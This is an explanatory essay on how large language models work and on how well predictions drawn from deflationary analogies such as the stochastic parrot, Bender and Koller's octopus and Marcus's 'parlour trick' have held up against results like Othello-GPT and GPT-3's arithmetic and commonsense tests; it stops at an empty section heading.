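# Deflationary analogies for large language models and the record of the limits predicted from them

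## How language models work and how an analogy becomes a prediction

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since 2019 researchers and commentators have compared them to parrots, parlour tricks, blurry JPEGs, autocomplete, retrieval engines and plagiarists. People use these deflationary analogies to claim that a model is only some simpler, familiar thing, and so can do less than it seems to. Many of the analogies came with a prediction that language models would never manage some task, and by December 2026 enough time has passed to check many of these predictions. Checking them fairly requires some knowledge of how the models work, because critics often had one kind of system in mind and later tests used another.

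### Next-token prediction

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's model GPT-4 takes in as three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Take the unfinished sentence "She filled the kettle and put it on the". The probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

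| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| stove | 0.62 |
| table | 0.12 |
| hob | 0.10 |
| counter | 0.05 |
| floor | 0.02 |
| all other tokens together | 0.09 |

A separate rule then picks one token. If it picks the most likely one, the sentence always ends in "stove". If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the sentence ends in "hob" about one time in ten. The program adds the chosen token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

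Training sets the probabilities, starting from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random and whose guesses are no better than chance. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability *p* the model assigned to the token that came next and computes a penalty, −ln *p*. In the kettle example, the penalty is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48, if the next token is "stove", and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, if it is "counter". The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over billions of steps.

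That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. As Millière and Buckner put it, a model trained this way has no intrinsic preference for truthful language. When asked for a source on an obscure subject, it can produce an author, a title and a year that look like a real reference but belong to no existing work. This is usually called hallucination, which means fluent output that states something false as if it were known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers evidence published before December 2025, lists fabricated information among the failures that developers could reduce, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

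### From base model to agent

A network that has had only this first training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given an exam question, it may answer it or write a second exam question, since documents with exam questions can continue either way. GPT-3, which drew many of the early criticisms, was a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Critics sometimes confined their claims to a "pure language model", meaning a system trained only to predict text.

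Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers train the model further on example answers written by people. They also have people rank several of the model's responses to the same request, train a second model to predict those rankings, and use its scores to adjust the first. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these methods change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than just adding a filter on top. Post-training also changes what "it just predicts the next word" means. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities no longer estimate how text on the web would continue. They are shifted towards responses that raters liked or a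 checker accepted.

Developers train reasoning models to write out long intermediate working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next step, so it can correct a bad first guess before answering. In July 2025, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

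In an agent, a surrounding program treats some of the model's output as commands. It runs a search or executes code, for example, then adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this over many steps. Tools can change results a great deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to a public genetics database and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those were partly different models, so the gap does not measure the effect of tools alone. The same article also cites a comparison using only GPT-4, in which looking up current information raised the model's factual accuracy on a set of questions by 32.6 to 49.0%.

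### The three parts of a deflationary analogy

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, defines an analogy as a comparison with a "resulting predictive or explanatory effect". We can check an analogy by testing the predictions people draw from it.

A deflationary analogy has three parts: a description of the mechanism, a comparison to something familiar, and a limit inferred from them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, gave all three when he discussed GPT-3 in a 2022 interview, Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*. He described GPT-3 as an autocomplete system that predicts next words and sentences, and compared it to a phone that continues what you have started typing. As for the limit, he said that a person can work out that Thomas Edison cannot be president any more because Edison is dead,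 but GPT-3 "cannot make that inference".

The description "next-token predictor" was true of GPT-3, which could not rule out a dead president. It is also true of the models that won gold at the mathematics Olympiad, which wrote out their proofs one token at a time. The description therefore cannot on its own explain the limit. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts the description but argues that it is not all that LLMs are.

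Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues make the point more generally in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They discuss whether models have minds, but their reasoning also applies to abilities. One can explain any output as next-token prediction, so the explanation gives no guidance about which outputs to expect, and people tend to apply it after the fact. The phrase also covers a very wide range of tasks, including arithmetic, such as completing "2 + 2 =", and simple logic, such as completing a syllogism about Socrates. A given model may well fail to learn either from its training text, but one has to examine the model to find out.

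The likeness is a separate source of error, because readers carry over what they know about the familiar thing. People know how poor a phone's suggestions are, and the word "autocomplete" brings that to mind whether or not it applies to a network many thousands of times larger. The word "compression" can also mislead. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) confirms that training is compression in the sense of information theory, but warns that a lay reader may take the word to mean something else. A reader who is correctly told that training is compression may wrongly picture a folder of shrunken files inside the model.

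The inferred limits may still be true, but inferring them requires another premise that connects the mechanism to the limit. Millière and Buckner call leaving out that premise the redescription fallacy. The better critics did supply one. For example, some argued that text by itself contains no link to the things it is about, and others that small errors multiply over a long answer. Most of the real disagreement is over premises like these, and they deserve more attention than the parrot and phone analogies.

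The analogies also overlap. In the same answer to Undark, Marcus went from autocomplete to "a parrot, or a plagiarist". The phrase most particular to Marcus is "parlour tricks", which The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* quotes from *New Scientist*. Marcus and Davis (2020) had by then published a set of GPT-3's stranger answers to everyday questions. The table credits each analogy to someone who did much to spread it or made a well-known argument for it. That person did not always coin it.

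| Analogy | Popularised by | When | Inferred limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus, stochastic parrot | Emily Bender, linguist, with co-authors | 2020–2021 | Cannot get meaning from text alone |
| Parlour trick | Gary Marcus, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis | 2020–2022 | Cannot reason reliably about everyday situations |
| Blurry JPEG | Ted Chiang, science-fiction writer | 2023 | Rephrases the web without grasping its principles |
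| Autocomplete | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | 2023 | Errors build up over long answers; cannot plan ahead |
| Approximate retrieval | Subbarao Kambhampati, computer scientist | 2023 | Cannot plan or reason through unfamiliar problems |
| Plagiarism | Noam Chomsky, linguist | 2023 | Cannot produce anything new |

The right-hand column simplifies the arguments behind it. Lin points out that several of these phrases began as analogies or arguments with a limited scope, and only became general theories of what language models are when other people reused them.

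### Scoring a predicted limit

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims of impossibility. They note that the conservation of energy amounts to a forecast that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. Their study also gives a good reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions. Nine volunteers assessed 172 predictions about 2009 that the futurist Ray Kurzweil published in 1999, and 42% of their assessments were true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Kurzweil is an optimist about AI, but there is no reason to think that sceptics are better at grading themselves.

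A claimed limit counts as a prediction only if its author stated it in advance, so even a good explanation of a known failure does not qualify. The evidence is the text as written at the time. Armstrong and colleagues set aside authors' later clarifications, because people misremember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were.

Testing a prediction also requires knowing which kind of system the author meant. A claim about pure language models is narrower than one about neural networks, and much narrower than one about AI. Marcus's remark about Edison was specifically about GPT-3, so strictly speaking a later model's success doesn't refute it.

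Tests can also mislead in either direction. A model may pass because the questions and answers were in its training data. New questions are the best protection against this, though Grzankowski and colleagues observe that nobody has settled how different a question must be to count as new. A model may fail for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested. Models were known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", usually because they received the word as chunks, something like "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters.

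The last question is whether the prediction has a deadline. "By 2025" sets one, but "never" does not. A single sound counterexample can refute a "never" prediction at any time, while no number of failures by models can conclusively confirm it.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- Held: systems of the kind named still cannot do the task, as of December 2026.
- Failed: a system of the kind named has done it, on a test that rules out memorised answers.
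- Failed only for a different kind of system than the one named.
- Untestable: no result that anyone could obtain would count against the claim.

The third verdict is common enough to need defending. Suppose a critic wrote in 2021 that a system trained only on text could not reliably multiply large numbers, and an agent now does it by running a calculator. The agent's success doesn't refute the critic's claim, but anyone who relied on that claim to predict what AI products would be able to do was misled. Recording the prediction simply as "held" would hide that. Some philosophers now draw the line in the same place. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reasoning models in particular should no longer be called stochastic parrots.

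Most untestable claims are about understanding. The classic example is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a locked room and following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies convinced people outside that he spoke Chinese, though he understood none of it. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the argument puts no limit on what a machine can do. In Searle's view, a computer could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing, so no test of behaviour could prove him wrong.

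Whether a test bears on such a claim depends on the definition of understanding. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. Exams and experiments can provide evidence about functional understanding but very little about the experiential kind.

Critics often made both sorts of claim together. In 2022 Marcus said that GPT-3 did not understand what it was talking about and that it could not make the inference about Edison. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could test the second claim, whatever they took understanding to be. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the testable part of a claim even when its author meant to make a purely philosophical point. They also recommend choosing the most reasonable version of that part, without exaggerating it to make it easier to refute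 or weakening it to make it safe. The author may not agree with the result. This step takes some judgement, and it is where a scorer's own sympathies are most likely to influence the assessment.

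## Text without meaning: the octopus and the stochastic parrot

The stochastic parrot has a more careful argument behind it than most of these analogies, and that argument was published before it. Bender and Koller (2020) claimed in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The two linguists presented the paper that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, about two years after the dispute began on Twitter.

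The claim depends on how they define "form" and "meaning". Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a person can use *e* to convey. "Open the window!" pairs with the wish to have a particular window open. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*, which usually takes some knowledge of the situation. Anyone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a person just back from China.

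Intents are about something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world. A model's training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it could teach the model the relation between the two. The missing connection between words and the things they are about is called grounding. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese.

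### The octopus on the cable

In their main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an old telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time, O learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

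O manages small talk, because a reply only has to fit what came before it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for B's thoughts. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be quite satisfied, but in Bender and Koller's view only A has given the reply meaning, as people did with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The bear eats A, but Bender and Koller write that O would otherwise have failed the test at this point.

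Bender and Koller argue that O could not keep bluffing because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". Their step from the mechanism to the limit depends on this premise, which assumes that a learner without meaning can only use stored responses. A critic can reject the premise by arguing that a good enough predictor might work out something about whatever produced the messages.

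The argument resembles Searle's Chinese room but includes a riskier prediction. Searle allowed that the man in the room might answer perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, Koller said in the conference chat that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a system. The essay also points out that this claim commits its proponents to very little. No number of passed tests can refute it, although a single failure can support it, so the examples have to be scored one at a time.

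Two of these examples are narrower than the octopus. In the first, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. It is then asked to run a program and give the result. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and say this is the point, because the unfairness comes from what the training data leave out.

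Colleagues had told Bender and Koller that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state what another piece should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that these provide partial grounding, though they thought a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. They also considered translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. If these became as accurate as systems trained on human translations, they wrote, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding.

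### "Three plus five equals"

In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". They printed five continuations without selecting among them. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. The "seven" appeared in a conversation between Elsa and Olaf, characters from the film *Frozen*. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

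This predicted limit is unusually clear because it specifies a task and a kind of system, which the paper defines as anything trained only to predict strings.

OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2020, before the conference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, included ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, phrased as questions like "What is 48 plus 76?". The few-shot prompts contained some worked examples, while the zero-shot prompts contained none. The zero-shot scores in the table are those listed in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

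| Task | Correct, zero-shot | Correct, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 could certainly have memorised the answer to "three plus five", since that sum must appear many times on the web. Two-digit addition is also a weak test of whether it can calculate, because there are only 10,000 possible questions, but three-digit addition has a million. OpenAI searched the training data for its three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that looking up memorised answers would not explain.

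Still, GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, and its accuracy dropped steeply between three and five digits, which one would not expect from a system that had learned addition as a rule. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on such models, reports that arithmetic accuracy was highly correlated with how often the numbers appeared in text. It attributes part of the problem to tokenization, which splits large numbers into unpredictable pieces. The writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented with GPT-3 in June 2020, notes on the page *GPT 3* that adding commas to the numbers improved its arithmetic enormously.

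Newer base models do arithmetic far better than GPT-3, which was also a base model, so a defender of the prediction can't put all the later progress down to post-training or calculators. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four newer base models on simple addition and subtraction, with no instruction tuning and no special training in arithmetic. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 got everything right, and the lowest score from the other two models was 98.5%.

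*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, adds numbers of up to nine digits. It found that the model had not learned a general rule for addition, though one would expect a model that succeeds at arithmetic to have one. This complicates the claim that the model understands addition, but the models' scores still count against the claim that a pure language model cannot add.

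The prediction failed for the kind of system Bender and Koller named. They could reply that the many sums printed with their answers in web text might count as partial grounding, as unit tests do. But then every model trained on ordinary web text is partly grounded, and their thesis no longer applies even to GPT-2, which they used to illustrate it. They also counted unit tests only if the system was equipped to recognise them, and OpenAI had done nothing to equip GPT-3 to recognise worked sums.

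### Bears, programs and translations

The bear example is harder to score. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue a story in which Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and he has only sticks, and a survivalist starts to reply. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, the reply was just "#YouCanDoIt", and then the police arrived. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "hug it and die".

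These are bad answers, but *To Dissect an Octopus* fairly objects that the test took GPT-2 "out-of-task". The octopus had to produce B's replies, which it had practised predicting, but GPT-2 was trained to predict web pages and then had to give correct sums and sound survival advice. A page that opens with a man shouting about a bear is quite likely to be a comic story, so a silly continuation may be a good prediction. *GPT 3* argues more bluntly that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it.

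Branwen put several of the paper's prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some changes to the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. *To Dissect an Octopus* doubts that this proves much, since Branwen had to engineer the prompt and GPT-3 might have been recalling something like the National Park Service's bear guidance. That is a good reason not to count the bear prediction as failed on this evidence. A proper test would need an emergency that nobody had written about and a prompt fixed in advance.

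Bender commented in the conference chat that the thought experiment was meant to show what is missing from O's input, and that it did not really matter when O could fool A. But the paper also draws conclusions about output. Bender and Koller say that O cannot come up with useful advice, and they print GPT-2's bad advice in support.

OpenAI's paper has two other results that bear on the octopus. About 80 people tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Bender and Koller had already allowed that O could handle undemanding conversation, so this result damages their argument less than it might seem to. The other result is closer to the catapult example, in which A brings up something new. Given the definition of an invented verb, "to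 screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 produced "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The sentence is slightly off, but it could describe a toy sword fight. OpenAI tried only a handful of such words, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

The Java prediction has a different problem. Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests excludes most real code from its scope. If a model trained on GitHub correctly predicted what unfamiliar programs print, that would refute the claim as most readers would take it, that one cannot learn what code does by reading code. The paper's qualified claim would still stand, because the training data include unit tests, and probably comments and documentation that show sample output. The question has to stay open without an experiment that first removes all of this material from the training data.

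The prediction about photographs still stands, because the models that answer questions about pictures learned from images paired with text. Bender and Koller had said in 2020 that adding photographs to the training text was a promising way to provide grounding.

On translation, GPT-3 resembles the case Bender and Koller worried about, except that its web training text included some bilingual pages. Only 7% of its training data was in languages other than English, and nobody trained it specifically to translate. OpenAI flagged a quarter of one German–English test set as possibly overlapping with the training data, but the flagged examples it inspected matched in only one language and were not paired translations. *GPT 3* cites later work by Reynolds and McDonell showing that OpenAI had substantially underestimated the model's French-to-English ability because of a badly chosen prompt. None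 of this establishes that GPT-3 matched systems trained on human translations. Even if it had translated perfectly, Bender and Koller could say that translation turned out not to need understanding, so translation results can't test their claim about meaning, whatever they show about ability.

### The parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

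A few lines earlier they make the stronger claim that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world", or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They add that it "can't have been", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The 2020 paper was mostly about the link between words and things. Here they also deny that anything inside the system represents the world, and researchers can investigate whether anything does.

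Most of the paper is about other things. It asks whether ever larger models are worth building, and cites an estimate that training one model and automatically searching for its best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It also argues that a huge dataset need not be diverse. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", which would also have removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for datasets that grow too large for anyone to describe afterwards, and recommend that developers collect only as much data as they have the budget to document.

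"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns about fluent text for which no one is accountable. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. These arguments don't depend on the parrot analogy. A model that represented the world accurately could still reproduce the prejudices of its training text, and errors become harder to spot as the prose improves.

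### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether predicting sequences can produce a model of a world uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player must therefore know which colour is on which square to work out the legal moves.

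Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, so a game was a "sentence" of labels such as C5 and D6. The network saw only these lists of moves and was never given a board, the rules, or any hint that C4 is next to B4.

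On new games its top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained it again without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was then 0.02%.

This result is already a problem for the octopus argument. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, points out that a look-up table could not have produced it, because the network had never received the relevant "stimulus-response pairs". Bender and Koller used the same phrase for what O would have to memorise.

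Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game, and trained a second, much smaller program called a probe to predict from them whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong more than 20% of the time. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so its low error on the trained network depended on what that network had learned.

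A probe can read the board from the activations even if the network does not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers adjusted the activations partway through a game until the probe reported one changed square, for example a white disc turned black, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network relies on this internal board, its predicted moves should be legal for the edited position, not the one the move list produced. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in real play and 1,000 that cannot. If the edits had no effect, the predictions would have contained an average of 2.68 errors on the possible positions and 2.59 on the impossible ones. The actual averages were 0.12 and 0.06.

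One objection is that the more complex probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same trained network represents the board linearly after all, which mostly answers the objection. Another is that a result from one small network proves little. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and found that they too learned the layout of the board.

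The objection that Othello is a toy is harder to answer. A list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas newspaper articles don't determine the state of the world, and some of them are wrong. When Li and colleagues trained the network on about 112,000 championship games instead of the 20 million random ones, its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, so even in a toy world the result depends heavily on the training data. They left open whether anything similar happens in models trained on natural language.

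Bender and Koller could also argue that this is still not meaning, because the random games express nobody's intent and the researchers had to supply the labels used to train the probe to match activations to squares. On this view, the network has learned the structure of the game, but people have connected that structure to an actual board. Yuan and Søgaard partly answer this objection by reporting up to 99% accuracy for what they call *unsupervised* grounding, which uses no such labels. But an Othello board inside a computer is still very different from a physical object such as the coconut in Bender and Koller's example.

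The experiment does undermine Bender and colleagues' 2021 argument that a language model's text could not be grounded in a model of the world because of what the training data lacked. Othello-GPT fits their definition of a language model, a system trained to predict strings of tokens, and it formed a working model of its world from training data that included neither boards nor listeners. Researchers have to determine model by model how much of the larger world a chatbot represents, and how accurately.

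### A description or a hypothesis

In May 2026 Bender replied to critics that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, so experiments cannot refute it. This is reasonable for part of the 2021 passage. A base model does produce text according to probabilities learned from other text, and no test result will change that. But the passage also denied that the systems had any model of the world and gave a reason why they could not have one, and the 2020 paper specified sums they could not do. Those are claims about what the systems contain and can do.

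Bender has also reportedly told a lecture audience that when a model's output is correct, this is "just by chance". As a claim about how often models are right, this is false. GPT-3 answered four out of five three-digit additions correctly, while someone who always answered 999, the most likely total, would be right about once in a thousand tries. The remark can also be read as a reminder that the training penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. That is fair for base models, but it fits much less well once developers reward a model for answers that a checker has accepted.

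The argument still holds where it relies only on its definition of meaning. If meaning is a relation between expressions and speakers' intents, a system that has received only expressions has never been shown the intents. It also cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has no way to receive the objects. Nothing in the later experiments contradicts this. Bender and Koller's evidence about children is also consistent with it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn words best when an adult names what they are already looking at. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it does not set a limit on a machine that learns differently from far more text.

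From this definition, Bender and Koller expected that a system without meaning would be unable to do certain things with words, including addition, but such systems turned out to be able to add. People who accept the definition should therefore be careful about using it to predict what a model will get wrong.

Bender and Koller said that their octopus argument does not cover systems trained on tasks that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, such as reading comprehension, since these systems might learn some aspects of meaning. Today's chatbots are also trained on people's ratings and on code that a computer runs, and many take in photographs. By the terms of the 2020 paper, the argument does not cover them.

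## The parlour trick: exposing models with awkward questions

Bender and Koller argued from what the training data lacked, while people who call a language model a parlour trick focus more on its audience. They say the model produces fluent text with very little intelligence behind it, and readers supply the intelligence they see in it.

The usual precedent is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by turning what a person had typed into a question. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) draws the lesson from ELIZA that people easily project understanding onto a chatbot. An older precedent is Clever Hans, a horse famous in early-1900s Berlin for tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans was watching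 the questioner, who made a slight, unintended movement when the taps reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, or Hans couldn't see the questioner, the horse usually got it wrong.

Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans without the cues its audience had been giving. The equivalent test for a chatbot is an ordinary-sounding question that no stock reply fits, and several critics tried such questions between 2020 and 2024.

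### Grape juice and a bathing suit

OpenAI had not given Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3, so in August 2020 a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained suit trousers owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear it to court. GPT-3 answered a question about where to find some clothes left at the dry cleaner's with "I have a lot of clothes."

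Marcus and Davis (2020) printed six of these failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They explained the grape juice answer as a kind of cutting and pasting, because a death often follows sentences about someone who can't smell a drink and drinks it anyway. They concluded that more data would make such a system more fluent, but "it does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

Marcus and Davis (2020) also published the full list of 157 tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which gives a less one-sided picture than the article. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many. Readers therefore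 cannot calculate a failure rate from the list.

Marcus and Davis also marked the answers strictly, and they had written the prompts themselves. In one test, a diner with no spoon tries to drink cold soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 wrote that the diner had to ask a neighbour to share a spoon. They marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, although asking to share a spoon is surely more sensible than drinking soup with eyeglasses.

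In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave the six published failures to a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In the new answers, the grape juice was harmless and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. The lawyer still chose the bathing suit, but the answer included a note that this would not normally be appropriate in court. Alexander expected larger models to fix most such mistakes. He thought critics kept declaring that some task needed true intelligence, and a bigger pattern-matcher then did it within a year or two.

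Davis and Marcus fairly objected that Alexander had retested only the failures, which could reveal improvement but not deterioration. They then ran 80 of their prompts on the newer version. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Some answers had got worse. For a question about how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020, but the 2022 version gave five. The new mistakes were subtler, though, and far fewer answers were bizarre.

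Some people suspected OpenAI of patching the publicised examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that had once drawn rambling answers about krill prices and now drew the same sensible reply every time. Alexander had earlier retried some prompts that Marcus had used on GPT-2, and checked for patching by trying a similar new example alongside each one. He found no sign that anyone had added Marcus's examples by hand.

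In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models had fixed some of the examples but denied that they had fixed the general problems. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, though it might take three paragraphs to break it instead of one. This prediction is much safer than one about grape juice, because almost any model will fail somewhere if two experts spend a day looking. It could come true even if the model had improved enormously.

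### How many feet fit in a shoe?

In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, semantics and ethics. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it answered 50000. When they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it wrote a scene in which a man and a boy trade questions about shoes and yards. When they asked what it thought about black people, it repeated racist stereotypes. Floridi and Chiriatti concluded that any interpretation of GPT-3 as the start of general artificial intelligence was "merely uninformed science fiction".

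Blunt, in *Imitating Imitation*, argues that the tests were too badly designed to support this conclusion. The equation GPT-3 failed used numbers of a size that OpenAI had already reported it handled poorly. The tests left out three-digit sums, which GPT-3 mostly got right.

The shoe prompt started with a lower-case letter and ended with a stray closing quotation mark, so it looked like the end of a line of dialogue, and GPT-3 continued the story. Blunt gave the same text to the smaller GPT-2 and also got dialogue. When Blunt added the labels "Question" and "Answer", GPT-2 replied "One" and attributed the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken. Floridi and Chiriatti did not report their settings or number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the printed answer was typical. Blunt also questions whether "one" is the only right answer, because Blunt's cat can fit all four feet into a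 shoe.

The ethics test is similarly weak support for the conclusion, which was about capability. The stereotypes are a good reason to be careful about using GPT-3, but they are little evidence of how capable it is. Simple arithmetic was a bad choice of evidence for a lasting limit, since later base models could do it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in Egypt

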